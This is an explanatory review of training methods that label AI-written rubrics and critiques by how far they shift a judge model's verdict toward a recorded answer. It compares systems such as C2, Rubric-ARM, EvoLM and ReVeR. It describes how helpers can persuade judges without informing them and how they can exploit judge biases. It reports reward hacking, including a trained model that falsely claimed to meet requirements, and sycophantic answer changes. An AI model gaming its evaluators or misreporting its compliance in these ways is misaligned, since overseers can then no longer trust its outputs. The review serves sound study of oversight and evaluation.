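# Labeling assistance by its effect on an evaluator's verdict

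## What does it mean to call help "helpful" because of its effect on a verdict?

Some methods for training language models label advice by its effect on which of two answers a model picks. One model writes the advice, which may be a hint, an explanation, a critique or a list of grading criteria, and a second model reads it and picks an answer. The developer labels the advice "helpful" if it moves the pick toward the answer already recorded as correct and "misleading" if it moves the pick away, so no one has to read the advice and judge its quality. The developer then uses the labeled advice to train the model that writes advice, the model that reads it, or both.

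The *helper* is the model or person that produces the advice. The *judge* is the model or person that reads it and gives a verdict. The *gold label* is the answer or preference recorded as correct for the item. Whoever does the tagging has this label, the judge does not see it, and the helper may or may not. The word "gold" overstates the label's reliability. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human judgments, points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often only better than the alternative. Sometimes every available answer is wrong.

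### Margin and verdict shift

In an invented item, a user asks which covers more land, Algeria or Greenland. Response A is "Algeria, at about 2.4 million square kilometers against 2.2 million." Response B is "Greenland, easily. It is the largest island in the world." The gold label is A, which is correct in this case. Greenland looks bigger on many world maps because they stretch land near the poles. Without help, the judge puts 40% on A and 60% on B, so its verdict is wrong.

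The helper then writes two alternative criteria, and the judge evaluates the item again under each. The first is "Does the response rest on measured areas, and not on how large a place looks on a map?" The second is "Does the response mention what the place is best known for?"

| Help given to the judge | Probability of A | Margin | Verdict shift | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.41 | | |
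| "Measured areas" | 70% | +0.85 | +1.25 | helpful |
| "Best known for" | 25% | −1.10 | −0.69 | misleading |

The *margin* is the judge's log-probability for the gold label minus its log-probability for the alternative. Without help, the margin is log 0.40 − log 0.60, or −0.41 in natural logarithms. A margin of zero means the judge gives both labels equal probability, and a positive margin means it gives the gold label more. The *verdict shift* is the margin with help minus the margin without it. Because margins are logarithms of odds, a shift multiplies the odds. The measured-areas criterion multiplies the original 2:3 odds by 3.5, to 7:3, while the best-known-for criterion halves them.

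A developer can also measure the shift in probability, which gives +30 and −15 percentage points here. The two scales can rank help differently. Help that takes a judge from 90% to 99% adds only 9 points of probability but 2.40 to the margin, nearly twice what the measured-areas criterion added. The tag also needs a cut-off. A criterion that took the judge from 40% to 45% would produce a positive shift but leave the verdict wrong, so someone has to decide whether "helpful" covers any shift toward the right verdict or requires the verdict to be right.

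### Why developers like the rule

The rule's main attraction is that it works with data that already exist. There are many collections of questions with known answers, and many of response pairs in which somebody marked a favorite. Collecting those preferences well is expensive; Lambert puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Most of these records contain no rubrics or critiques, and paying experts to write and grade them would add to the cost. Using the verdict shift as the label avoids that added cost, which is the argument Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) make in *C2* for tagging grading criteria this way. The developer runs the judge with and without the help and takes the tag from the difference between the two results.

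There is also a more principled reason to label help by its effect on the verdict, which is that help is meant to benefit someone. A critique that is accurate in every line but leaves its reader no better at choosing between two answers has arguably failed, and a grader who looked only at the critique might never notice. Measuring the effect on the judge at least measures something a useful critique should have.

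### Where the tags go

A tag has no effect until it is used in training, and several common ways of using it rely on a model that scores outputs. A *reward model* gives an output a single number as a proxy for a person's approval. Developers train it on pairs of outputs, one chosen and one rejected, so that the chosen output scores higher. In the standard version, as Lambert describes it, the probability that the chosen output wins is σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Inverting the logistic function gives r_c − r_r, which is the margin defined above with the chosen output as the gold label. An *LLM judge* does a similar job without a dedicated score. It is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to compare outputs and write a verdict.

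A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a judge uses to grade or compare responses. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum, r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y). The judge scores response y to prompt x on each criterion c_k, and the weight w_k sets how much that criterion counts. Whoever writes the criteria can therefore change which response wins without editing either response.

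In *reinforcement learning from a judge's score*, a model produces outputs, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the judge is an AI system, this is commonly called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that votes eight times on each solution. The reward is the share of favorable votes, so six favorable votes earn 0.75. The judge is *frozen*, meaning that training never updates it.

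*Preference training* uses the pairs without a separate scoring model. It makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method. If a developer trained the helper in the Algeria example this way, the measured-areas criterion would be the chosen output and the best-known-for criterion would be the rejected one.

All of these methods optimize a stand-in for what the developer wants, which allows *reward hacking*, or raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors without doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r* for the true objective and r̃ for the stand-in, and defines hacking as what occurs when training steers a model toward outputs that maximize r̃ while r* gets worse. For a helper under the verdict-shift rule, r̃ is the judge's movement toward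 the gold label. The choice of r* is less obvious, because the developer presumably wants good advice, which can mean several things.

### Three things "helpful" can mean

In the plainest sense, assistance is helpful if the judge ends up with the right verdict. The tag matches this meaning to the extent that the gold label is correct.

A stricter reader would want the advice to contain valid reasons. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rubric-based evaluation into a sequence of decisions: which criteria matter, how the responses compare on each criterion, and how to combine those comparisons into a preference. A preference label checks only the last decision, so a model can pick a winner by its length or style and then fill in criteria to match without the label revealing it.

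*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a right verdict reached for poor reasons. A user wanted ads for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts and OpenAI's model o3-mini preferred the same set of ads. The experts objected that the losing ads ran over the limit, used hashtags and never named the product. The model credited the winning ads for their emoji and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", but it did not check the length.

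Invalid reasoning should reach the correct answer more often in comparisons than in mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a math problem has so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the correct one. A choice between two responses has only two outcomes, so random guessing is right half the time.

Validity also differs from *faithfulness*. An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) warn that a plausible explanation need not be faithful. They suggest checking the argument's content instead, because a reader can sometimes do that without knowing anything about the model's internals.

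Help can also be called "helpful" if the judge can still tell good help from bad after reading it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which an adviser picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. If the adviser is mostly truthful, the judge's accuracy will be high even though the judge isn't supervising the adviser at all.

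Their remedy is to compare how the judge responds when the adviser argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one. Suppose the judge believes the adviser with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The difference, log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, measures the advantage of arguing for the true answer. A judge that believes every adviser gives probability 1 both times, so the difference is zero. Such a judge can't be detected by measuring the shift toward the gold label, because that measure compares help with no help and leaves out an equal effort to argue for the wrong answer.

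The Algeria item shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose the helper also proposes the criterion "Which response contains more digits?" Response A has digits and response B has none, so the judge might again go from 40% to 70%. The shift would be +1.25 and the tag would be "helpful", as for the measured-areas criterion. The judge would reach the right verdict for a worthless reason, since the number of digits in a response has no bearing on the size of Algeria.

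Suppose the question stays the same, but the correct response is now "Algeria, by a little" and the wrong one is "Greenland, at 2,750,000 square kilometers against 2,381,700", with an invented figure for Greenland. A judge that follows the digits criterion picks the wrong answer, and notices no problem with either the original responses or these. The measured-areas criterion can also fail, because invented areas will satisfy it unless the judge knows the true ones, so even a sound reason depends on a judge that can check it.

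### Advisers with and without an opponent

Researchers who study whether a judge can resist bad advice mostly use two arrangements. In *consultancy*, a single unopposed adviser argues to the judge for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual version, in which the experimenter assigns the adviser an answer to defend, and that answer is correct half the time. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. In *debate*, two advisers with opposed interests argue before the same judge. Kenton and colleagues make those interests exactly opposed by giving the critic 1 − r when the model that wrote the solution earns r.

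Tagging help by how it shifts the verdict resembles a consultancy in which the reward always favors the correct side. The helper has no opponent, and the developer keeps the advice that moved the judge toward the gold label. During training, this ensures that the advice kept is advice that favored the correct answer, provided the label is right. When the helper later works on new questions, there is no label, and it could use what it has learned about moving the judge to support either answer.

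Looking for arguments to support a conclusion fixed in advance is usually called rationalization. Teachers also do this when they look for an explanation their class will understand, as does a mathematician trying to prove a conjecture she already believes. The forum post *Explanation vs Rationalization* attributes the difference to how much room a subject leaves for convincing arguments to wrong conclusions. Formal proof leaves almost none, interior design leaves plenty, and physics falls in between. On that view, searching for whatever convinces the judge is fairly harmless in subjects where false answers are hard to argue for, but risky in others. The judge matters as much as the subject, because an argument that a specialist would dismiss may convince a small model.

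Help is *informative* if its effect on the judge depends on what is true, so that it makes verdicts more accurate. It is *persuasive* if it moves the judge toward a chosen answer whether or not that answer is true. When the chosen answer is the gold answer (the one recorded as correct), both kinds can produce the same shift and earn the same tag. If a developer keeps the help that moved a judge toward the gold answer and trains models on it, the tag alone doesn't show whether this selects for informative or merely persuasive help.

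## How do current training systems apply this rule?

The system closest to the Algeria example is C2, which Kawabata and Sugawara trained on 5,000 response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. They built one version from Tulu3-8B-SFT and another from Qwen3-8B, both open models with about 8 billion parameters. At first, a single model writes rubrics as the helper and, under a different prompt, compares responses as the judge.

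### How C2 tags a rubric

Tagging starts with m∅, the judge's margin on an item without a rubric. The helper then writes 16 rubrics for that item. Each contains a short analysis of the user's request and a checklist of questions about helpfulness, completeness, safety or instruction-following. The judge goes through the item again under each rubric r, which gives a new margin m(r). Two thresholds decide the tag:

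- helpful if m(r) > max(0, m∅)
- misleading if m(r) < min(0, m∅)

The measured-areas criterion raised the Algeria margin from −0.41 to +0.85, so C2 would tag it helpful. A criterion that raised the judge's confidence in the correct answer only from 40% to 45% would get no tag, because the margin would still be below zero. If the judge is already right, a rubric counts as helpful only if it makes the judge more confident, and as misleading only if it makes the judge wrong.

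C2 keeps only two of the rubrics that pass, the one with the highest margin and the one with the lowest. If an item lacks either kind, the helper writes more rubrics in up to five further rounds. C2 discards the item if the pair is still incomplete after that.

The helper sees both responses while it writes, but not the label. It can still judge one response better and write accordingly. In one example from Kawabata and Sugawara, the untrained Tulu3 model writes in its analysis that Assistant A's answer is more accurate. The judge reads the analysis along with the checklist.

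Both the helper and the judge then train on the two rubrics. DPO trains the helper to favor the helpful rubric. The judge trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same input and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It trains on each item without a rubric, with the helpful rubric and with the misleading one. When it has a rubric, it must first label the rubric helpful or misleading and then pick a response. The reward gives a weight of 0.6 to picking the correct response, 0.3 to labeling the rubric correctly and 0.1 to the output format.

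In use, the trained helper writes one rubric per item. If the judge labels the rubric misleading, C2 discards the verdict reached with it and has the judge compare the responses again without a rubric. This check also depends on the tags, because the judge learned from them to recognize the kind of rubric that had pushed its own untrained version toward the wrong verdict.

### What C2's results support

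Kawabata and Sugawara tested C2 on four benchmarks of responses with known preferences. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same preferences, no rubrics | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Same judge, with rubrics from the untrained model | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| Same judge, with rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |

C2 beats the rubric-free judge by 3.3 and 3.8 points. With Qwen3-8B, it also matches rubrics from a model four times the size, but with Tulu3 it falls 12 points short. C2 generates over twice as much text per item, so Kawabata and Sugawara also gave the rubric-free judge the same amount of computation by taking several votes from it. C2 still led by about 2 to 3 points. Its preferences were also better training data. A Tulu3 model trained on them won 25.0% of length-adjusted comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark,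 against 19.0% for one trained on the rubric-free judge's preferences.

C2's results are evidence for the rule because verdicts became more accurate on benchmarks whose labels played no part in training and were hidden from the helper. The ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) suggest that better rubrics account for the smaller part of the gain. On three of the benchmarks, full C2 averages 64.5% with Tulu3 and 83.5% with Qwen3. Using the untrained helper instead lowers these averages by 1.2 and 1.5 points, while using a judge that never learned to assess rubrics lowers them by 1.8 and 2.3 points.

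Removing the misleading rubrics from training lowers scores the most, by 3.6 and 2.8 points. But it changes the training of both the helper and the judge. The helper can only imitate helpful rubrics, rather than learn from the contrast between helpful and misleading ones, and the judge is no longer trained to reject rubrics. The result therefore shows that the misleading rubrics matter, but not whether the helper or the judge benefits from them.

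The judge's caution seems to work. When Kawabata and Sugawara raised the share of poor rubrics from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of the rubric-free judge with Qwen3 fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 rated each rubric from 1 to 5 to separate good rubrics from poor ones. Three hundred difficult items had at least one rubric rated 4 or 5 and one rated 1 or 2. With Qwen3, accuracy was 61.0% without a rubric, 74.7% with a high-rated one and 49.3% with a low-rated one. With Tulu3, the figures were 50.3%, 58.5% and 39.6%. Training the helper raised the average rating of its rubrics from 2.11 to 2.66 for Tulu3 and from 3.15 to 3.52 for Qwen3.

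These ratings are a weaker check than they look because they depend on the labels. Kawabata and Sugawara asked GPT-5 how accurately a rubric captures the user's intent and how well it distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. A rubric that points to the chosen response will rate well on the second criterion, and a judge following it will unsurprisingly pick that response more often. However, the rating prompt they print shows the two responses without marking which was chosen. GPT-5 may therefore have had to judge which was better, but its judgment would presumably match the label on most items.

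In a more independent check, Kawabata and Sugawara counted errors in 80 rubrics from the untrained Qwen3 helper and 80 from the trained one, without knowing which helper had written each. The share with no errors rose from 35% to 52.5%, and the share that were vague fell from 33.8% to 5%. However, 15 of the trained helper's rubrics included a requirement the user had not asked for, up from 10. Kawabata and Sugawara attribute this increase to training for criteria that separate the two responses. The increase is small enough to be chance, but one would expect the rule to produce this error, since an invented requirement can separate two responses as well as a real one.

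### Nearly every item yielded both kinds of rubric

Tulu3 produced both a helpful and a misleading rubric for 4,903 of the 5,000 items (98%), and Qwen3 did so for 4,648 (93%). Given the thresholds, each model reached the right verdict under one of its own rubrics and the wrong verdict under another on those items.

This is surprising because Kawabata and Sugawara also found that most rubrics barely changed trained judges' confidence when each item came with one randomly drawn rubric, though that test used harder items. The two results fit together if reversals are rare but the helper gets many tries. For example, if one rubric in 20 reverses the verdict on an item, the chance of drawing at least one such rubric is 56% in 16 draws and over 99% in 96 draws, the most that C2 allows.

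Some of those reversals could be noise. The judge writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its margin can differ between two runs with the same rubric. Keeping the highest and lowest of 16 or more margins tends to select runs where random variation was large, and the tag then attributes that variation to the rubric.

The retention figures can't show how often this happened. A model's rubrics do vary in quality, and if the model writes enough of them, nearly any item might get both a sound one and a confused one. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to run the judge again on the same rubrics and see whether the tags repeat. The tags can't be all noise, because a helper trained on pure noise should not have improved on the benchmarks or in the blind error count.

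### Rubrics written from the question alone

A helper that reads both responses can tailor its criteria to the one it favors. Several other systems from 2026 guard against this by showing the helper only the question.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system called Rubric-ARM. Its helper first learns to write rubrics by imitating ready-made ones, then learns from reward. The judge compares two responses using the helper's rubric, and the helper earns 1 if the verdict matches the recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't. One test item asks whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM's rubric required a response to address thumb wars directly, which ruled out a response about armed conflict that another judge had favored.

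Unlike C2, Rubric-ARM never measures the judge without a rubric, but this makes little difference in training. GRPO compares rubrics written for the same item, so subtracting the same no-rubric baseline from all their rewards would not change the comparison. However, Rubric-ARM's reward does not reflect how far a rubric shifts the verdict, because a narrowly correct verdict gets the same reward as a decisively correct one.

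Rubric-ARM trains both the judge and the helper, alternating between them and starting with the judge. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%. An earlier system with the same two roles but no reinforcement learning averaged 70.1%. Since the judge and the helper learn from the same labels, these averages don't measure how much each contributed.

EvoLM goes further and dispenses with human preferences. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, use one Qwen3-8B model both to answer questions and to write rubrics. A frozen judge with only 1.7 billion parameters scores each answer from 0 to 1 under the rubric. The reward for a rubric is

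R = 0.7 × (score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer) + 0.3 × format,

where the format term is 1 if the judge can parse the rubric and 0 otherwise. If the judge gives the preferred answer 0.9 and the other 0.4, a well-formed rubric earns 0.65. Every 50 steps, training switches between improving the rubrics and improving the answers.

EvoLM pairs an answer from the current model with one that the same model gave 20 to 100 training steps earlier, and labels the newer answer "preferred" on the assumption that it is better. Two other methods compare an answer to the real question with an answer to a guessed version of it, and an answer written with a rubric in view with one written without it. EvoLM describes an equal mix of all three methods as the default, but its ablation table marks the comparison of newer and older answers, used alone, as the main configuration.

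The gold label here can mean only that an answer came from later in training. That is reasonable while training improves the model. But if the model starts to exploit the judge, for instance by padding its answers, later answers will contain more padding and the helper will earn reward for criteria that favor padding. Nothing in the reward would reveal this mistake.

EvoLM's results suggest that this did not dominate. Its answering model averaged 69.3% on twelve outside benchmarks, against 67.5% for a model trained with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B and 66.7% for one trained with rubrics from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The rubrics also improved. On RewardBench 2, a test of choosing the best response, the small judge scored 26.2% with the untrained model's rubrics, 36.6% with GPT-4.1's and 46.0% with EvoLM's. EvoLM's rubrics also raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a larger judge not used in training,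 from 39.7% to 62.4%. Judges from other model families benefited less. OLMo-3-7B gained 3.4 points, and Mistral-7B lost 1.4 on this test but gained 11.1 on another.

Li and colleagues found that rubric criteria consisting of a bare label fell from 21.9% to 0.3% of the total, while those containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In one mathematics rubric, a single criterion carried 80% of the weight and included the expected answer, a maximum area of 144. The judge could look for that number without following the argument. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favors any criterion that widens the gap in scores, and a very small model matches numbers more reliably than it checks proofs.

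The helper had seen neither the answers nor a label, so it must have worked out the 144 itself. This kind of help is informative as long as the helper's solution is right. If the solution is wrong, the judge will match answers against the wrong number, and a judge this small probably won't notice. Because the rubric now largely determines the judge's verdict, that verdict is a much weaker check on the helper.

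### When the preference is a reward but never an input

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, October 2026) introduced ReVeR, a system that does not show the helper the label at any stage. Rubric-ARM does not go that far, because its helper first imitates rubrics from a teacher model that, as Liu and Wang point out, had contrasted the preferred and rejected responses. ReVeR is also *pointwise*, meaning that the judge scores each response without seeing the other. The rubric contains hard rules, which a response either meets or fails, and principles, which it can meet to some degree. The score is the number of hard rules met plus a fraction below 1 for the principles, so the principles only matter between responses that meet the same number of hard rules. The judge can run a short program to check rules that code can verify, such as word limits.

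In the first of two training stages, a stronger model writes a rubric from the instruction alone and scores the two responses in separate sessions. Liu and Wang use the label only afterward, to keep the examples in which the preferred response scored higher. They kept 30,310 of 41,388 pairs (73.2%). They sampled each pair once, without retrying failures, so this figure reflects how often the stronger model agreed with the label, whereas C2's retention figures partly reflect how many tries the helper got. ReVeR's helper and judge, each with 4 billion parameters, learn by imitating the remaining examples.

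In the second stage, the helper writes a rubric without seeing the responses or the label that marks which one is preferred. A fixed judge then scores the responses using that rubric. The verdict rule again sets the helper's reward, which is 1 if the judge scores the preferred response higher and 0 if it scores the two equally or the other one higher.

Liu and Wang then measured discrimination and fidelity separately. *Discrimination* is how often the rubric leads the judge to the preferred response. *Fidelity* is how closely the rubric's criteria match those that human experts wrote from the same instruction. A matching program compares the two lists without a judge, so a rubric can't gain fidelity by persuading one. The fidelity score, called F1, combines the share of the helper's criteria that match an expert's with the share of the experts' criteria that the helper found.

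| | After imitation | After reward from verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, average of 11 tests | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Fidelity (F1), chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Fidelity (F1), following instructions | 46.3 | 38.1 |

Rewarding the helper for its effect on the evaluator's verdicts made its rubrics slightly better for identifying the preferred response but clearly worse as descriptions of the task. On the chat prompts used to measure fidelity, accuracy barely changed, from 52.7% to 52.3%.

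The reward explains much of the shift from hard rules to generic qualities. If a user asks for an answer in Spanish and both responses are in Spanish, the rule "written entirely in Spanish" doesn't distinguish them, so the helper gets no reward for it. Scoring both responses from 0 to 100 on a principle such as accuracy nearly always produces some difference. After the second stage, the share of hard rules on instruction-following prompts fell from 66.1% to 52.5% as generic qualities replaced them. Liu and Wang found that many of the lost criteria were explicit requirements like the one about Spanish.

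These results are the most direct evidence so far that advice can affect a verdict in a way that doesn't reflect its quality, even when the label is hidden from the helper. However, matching expert criteria is an imperfect standard because experts can overlook a good criterion, and Liu and Wang trained each model only once. Rubric-ARM scored 23.6 and 34.9 on fidelity, below both versions of ReVeR.

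Liu and Wang also trained another model with Rubric-ARM as the reward. After training, 56 of its 541 answers on an instruction-following test included an explicit claim to have met the requirements, compared with one before training. Its strict accuracy on the same test fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

### Rewards for criticism

The same choices arise with critiques, except that the reader usually revises an answer instead of choosing between two. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that receives the critique. The model answers a science question, reads a stock comment, and then answers again. The comment challenges the first answer, supports it or asks for a check, but it contains no information about the question, so the model has to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The model's reward depends on both answers.

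| First answer | Second answer | Name of outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

After a wrong first answer, a right final answer scores 1.1 more than a wrong one. After a right first answer the gap is 1.6, so the reward puts more weight on keeping a correct answer than on repairing a wrong one. The reward is also higher for correcting a mistake than for being right both times, which could in principle teach a model to start with a mistake. Xu and colleagues reduce that risk by directing most of the training at the second answer. First-answer accuracy fell by at most 3 points on all three benchmarks for the smaller model and did not fall on any for the larger one.

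Counting all four outcomes in the reward improved second answers much more than rewarding the final answer alone. In the larger model, the final-answer reward left second answers only 0.17 points more accurate than first answers, about the same as with no training. The four-outcome reward raised this gain to 4.21 points, and the complete system, which includes a separate model that settles the final answer, raised it to 8.97. The complete system both corrected and spoiled more answers than the untrained model, but corrections increased far more. It corrected 13.5% of answers and spoiled 4.6%, compared with 2.8% and 2.7% before training.

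Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, train the model that writes the critique. Their tasks are creative writing and research reports, where there is no gold label, so a large open model, gpt-oss-120B, supplies every reward. They compared three:

- A *critique-quality* reward rates the critique alone, without looking at what the writer did with it.
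- An *outcome-gain* reward compares the draft with the revision and ignores what the critique contained.
- A joint reward, which they call TAIScore, looks at the whole exchange and asks whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it and whether that aspect of the text improved.

The outcome-gain reward is the most similar to the verdict-shift rule, because it scores help by whatever result follows. On a writing benchmark, first drafts averaged 72.33. Revisions gained 2.11 points with a critic trained on this reward, 1.90 with one trained on critique quality, and 2.78 with one trained on both.

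In their controls, asking the writer to revise without a critique added 0.97 points, nearly half of what the outcome-gain critic achieved. A critique that the joint critic had written for a different text added 0.55. The joint critic's advantage therefore depends on what its critiques contain. A reward that counts only the outcome would have credited each critique with improvement that the writer could have made alone.

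Scores from gpt-oss-120B defined success during training, so the results could reflect that model's preferences. When Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of the exchanges, the two models chose the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts, so the rankings are not specific to one judge. But both are language models following the same instructions, and they could share a bias toward the same kind of critique. In a small blind test, people agreed with the scores, preferring the writer trained with the joint critic's help to the original in 42 of 50 comparisons.

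The six systems differ in where the label enters, what earns the reward and whether the judge stays fixed.

| System | Who sees the label | What earns reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | Only the tagging and reward steps; the helper sees both responses | The rubric that moves the judge furthest toward the label, contrasted with the one that moves it furthest away | The untrained 8B model for tagging, later a trained version |
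| Rubric-ARM | The teacher model behind the rubrics first imitated, then the reward step; the helper sees the question | A verdict that matches the label | An 8B model, trained in turn with the helper |
| EvoLM | No human label; the later answer often counts as preferred | The gap between the two answers' scores | A frozen 1.7B model |
| ReVeR | A filter, then the reward step; the helper sees the instruction | A higher score for the preferred response | A 4B model that can run code, fixed while the helper learns from reward |
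| ReCrit | The grader that marks answers right or wrong | The change from first to second answer | The same grader |
| TAIScore | There is no label | A valid critique that the writer follows and that improves its target | gpt-oss-120B, never updated |

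## What does a shift toward the gold label measure?

Informative and persuasive help can move a judge equally far toward the gold label, so the size of the shift can't distinguish them. It matters more whether anyone used the label to write or choose the help.

### Help written before anyone consults the label

Suppose the judge in the Algeria item starts undecided, with 50% on each answer. The helper is *label-blind*, so it writes without seeing the gold label. It consults an old atlas that gets 80% of such comparisons right, and recommends whichever answer the atlas supports. The judge knows how often the atlas is right and is *calibrated*, so answers it considers 80% likely turn out right 80% of the time. It therefore moves to 80% for the recommended answer.

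The online note *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* writes this kind of update as a multiplication:

P(y | x, e) = P(y | x) × P(e | x, y) / P(e | x)

Here x is the item, y the label and e the help. The fraction is the probability of this help when y is the right answer, divided by its probability overall. For the atlas's pick it is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If the helper would write the same thing whichever answer was right, the fraction is 1 and the judge should not change the probability it gives y.

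The logarithm of the fraction is the gain in the gold label's log-probability. The gain is +0.47 when the atlas is right and −0.92 when it is wrong, which averages to +0.19 at 80% accuracy. For a calibrated judge, this average equals the *mutual information* between the help and the label, given the item, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Mutual information is never negative, and is zero when the two are independent.

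The next table varies the helper's accuracy and the judge's trust, for an undecided judge and two answers that are equally often right.

| Helper is right | Judge's probability for the helper's pick | Average gain in log-probability | Average verdict shift (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | +0.19 | +0.83 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | −0.22 | 0 |
| 80% | 99% | −0.24 | +2.76 |

In the third row, the helper guesses at random but persuades the judge every time. Its effects on the margin average exactly zero, and the average log-probability falls because a confident error lowers it more than a confident success raises it. A helper that can't see the gold label therefore gains nothing from persuasion alone. In the fourth row, the helper is right 80% of the time but makes the judge far too confident. The average margin rises even though the average log-probability falls, which is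 a weakness of the margin. With two answers, both scales rank rubrics on a single item identically, so C2's picks don't depend on which scale is used. But a developer who rewards the size of the shift across many items should prefer log-probability.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, train a model on ordinary text with this kind of reward. The model writes a short thought before it sees the next token (a word or part of a word). Its reward is the log-probability it then gives the actual token, minus the log-probability a slowly updated copy of the model gives that token without the thought. They prove that, for any given thought, the expected reward equals the amount by which the thought reduces average surprise at the next token. Their version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 36.0 on math and science benchmarks, compared with 30.3 before training and 30.9 after ordinary training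 on the same text. After identical further training, the three models scored 42.5, 39.3 and 39.9 respectively. The helper and judge are one network here, but the result is good evidence that the rule can select useful help when the label stays hidden.

The link to information holds only if the judge is calibrated. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) applies the same reward to the hidden reasoning a model does before drawing an image, and concludes that the expected reward can't fall below zero whatever the model does. That is true only if the predictions with and without the reasoning are both correct probabilities. The third row of the table is a counterexample in which the judge is too easily persuaded.

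Rewarding help for making the judge more certain would require no labels, but help that made the judge confidently wrong could also earn reward. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) describes this problem for a model that searches for documents, and bases its training reward on the probability of the correct answer instead.

### Information that a limited judge can use

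Mutual information assumes a judge with unlimited computing power, so it poorly fits most systems in the previous section. If a helper reads only the question and the responses, an unlimited judge could work out anything relevant from the same text. The help would then add no information about the label, even if it pointed out a mistake that every real judge had missed.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that depends on the reader. An encrypted message contains everything the plain text does, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to the reader. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise at Y that any rule in V can reach after reading X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The usable information is the difference:

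I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible rule, and it is zero for every reader if X and Y are independent. Unlike mutual information, it can grow through computation. For example, decrypting a message makes its information easier to use. A helper that finds the flaw in a long proof similarly makes the proof's information easier for the judge to use. To measure help, we compare the best predictions from the item alone with the best predictions from the item and the help together.

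In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta extend the measure to single items. They train one model with the input and another with a blank input, then compare the log-probabilities the two models assign to the gold label. The score can be negative for a single item, although the true average can't be.

A wrong label is one cause of a negative score. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring items were mislabeled. One of their datasets marks English sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, and it labels "Cynthia chewed." unacceptable, though many speakers would accept the sentence. That item scored −3.5 bits, which means that the model given the sentence assigned the recorded label about an eleventh of the probability that the model without the sentence assigned. On a mislabeled item, the verdict-shift rule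 would tag good advice as misleading.

The rule resembles this score but usually relies on a frozen judge not fitted to the labels, so help can make verdicts worse on average. A fitted reader can learn to ignore a useless input, an option Xu and colleagues build into their definition, but an actual judge may follow a poor rubric. When Kawabata and Sugawara gave trained judges one random rubric per item, Tulu3 moved away from the gold label substantially more often than toward it.

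A second consequence is that a helper can earn credit without knowing anything about the item. Suppose a judge always assigns 70% probability to the longer of two responses, although the longer one is right only half the time. The helper writes the same criterion for every item, "Do not prefer a response for its length", and this moves the judge to 50%. The average log-probability of the gold label rises by 0.09. This improvement is real, but it comes from knowledge of the judge, and the criterion would not improve a judge without the bias. With fitted models, the helper would earn no credit for the criterion, because the baseline model would have no length bias to correct.

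A better baseline can remove some of this credit. *IG-Search* (2026) trains a model to search for documents and compares the gold answer's log-probability given the retrieved documents with the average given random ones. It distinguishes this single-item score from Shannon information. For rubrics, the equivalent baseline would be rubrics written for other items. The fixed criterion about length would appear in both conditions, so its effect would cancel out.

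### The best of 16 random rubrics

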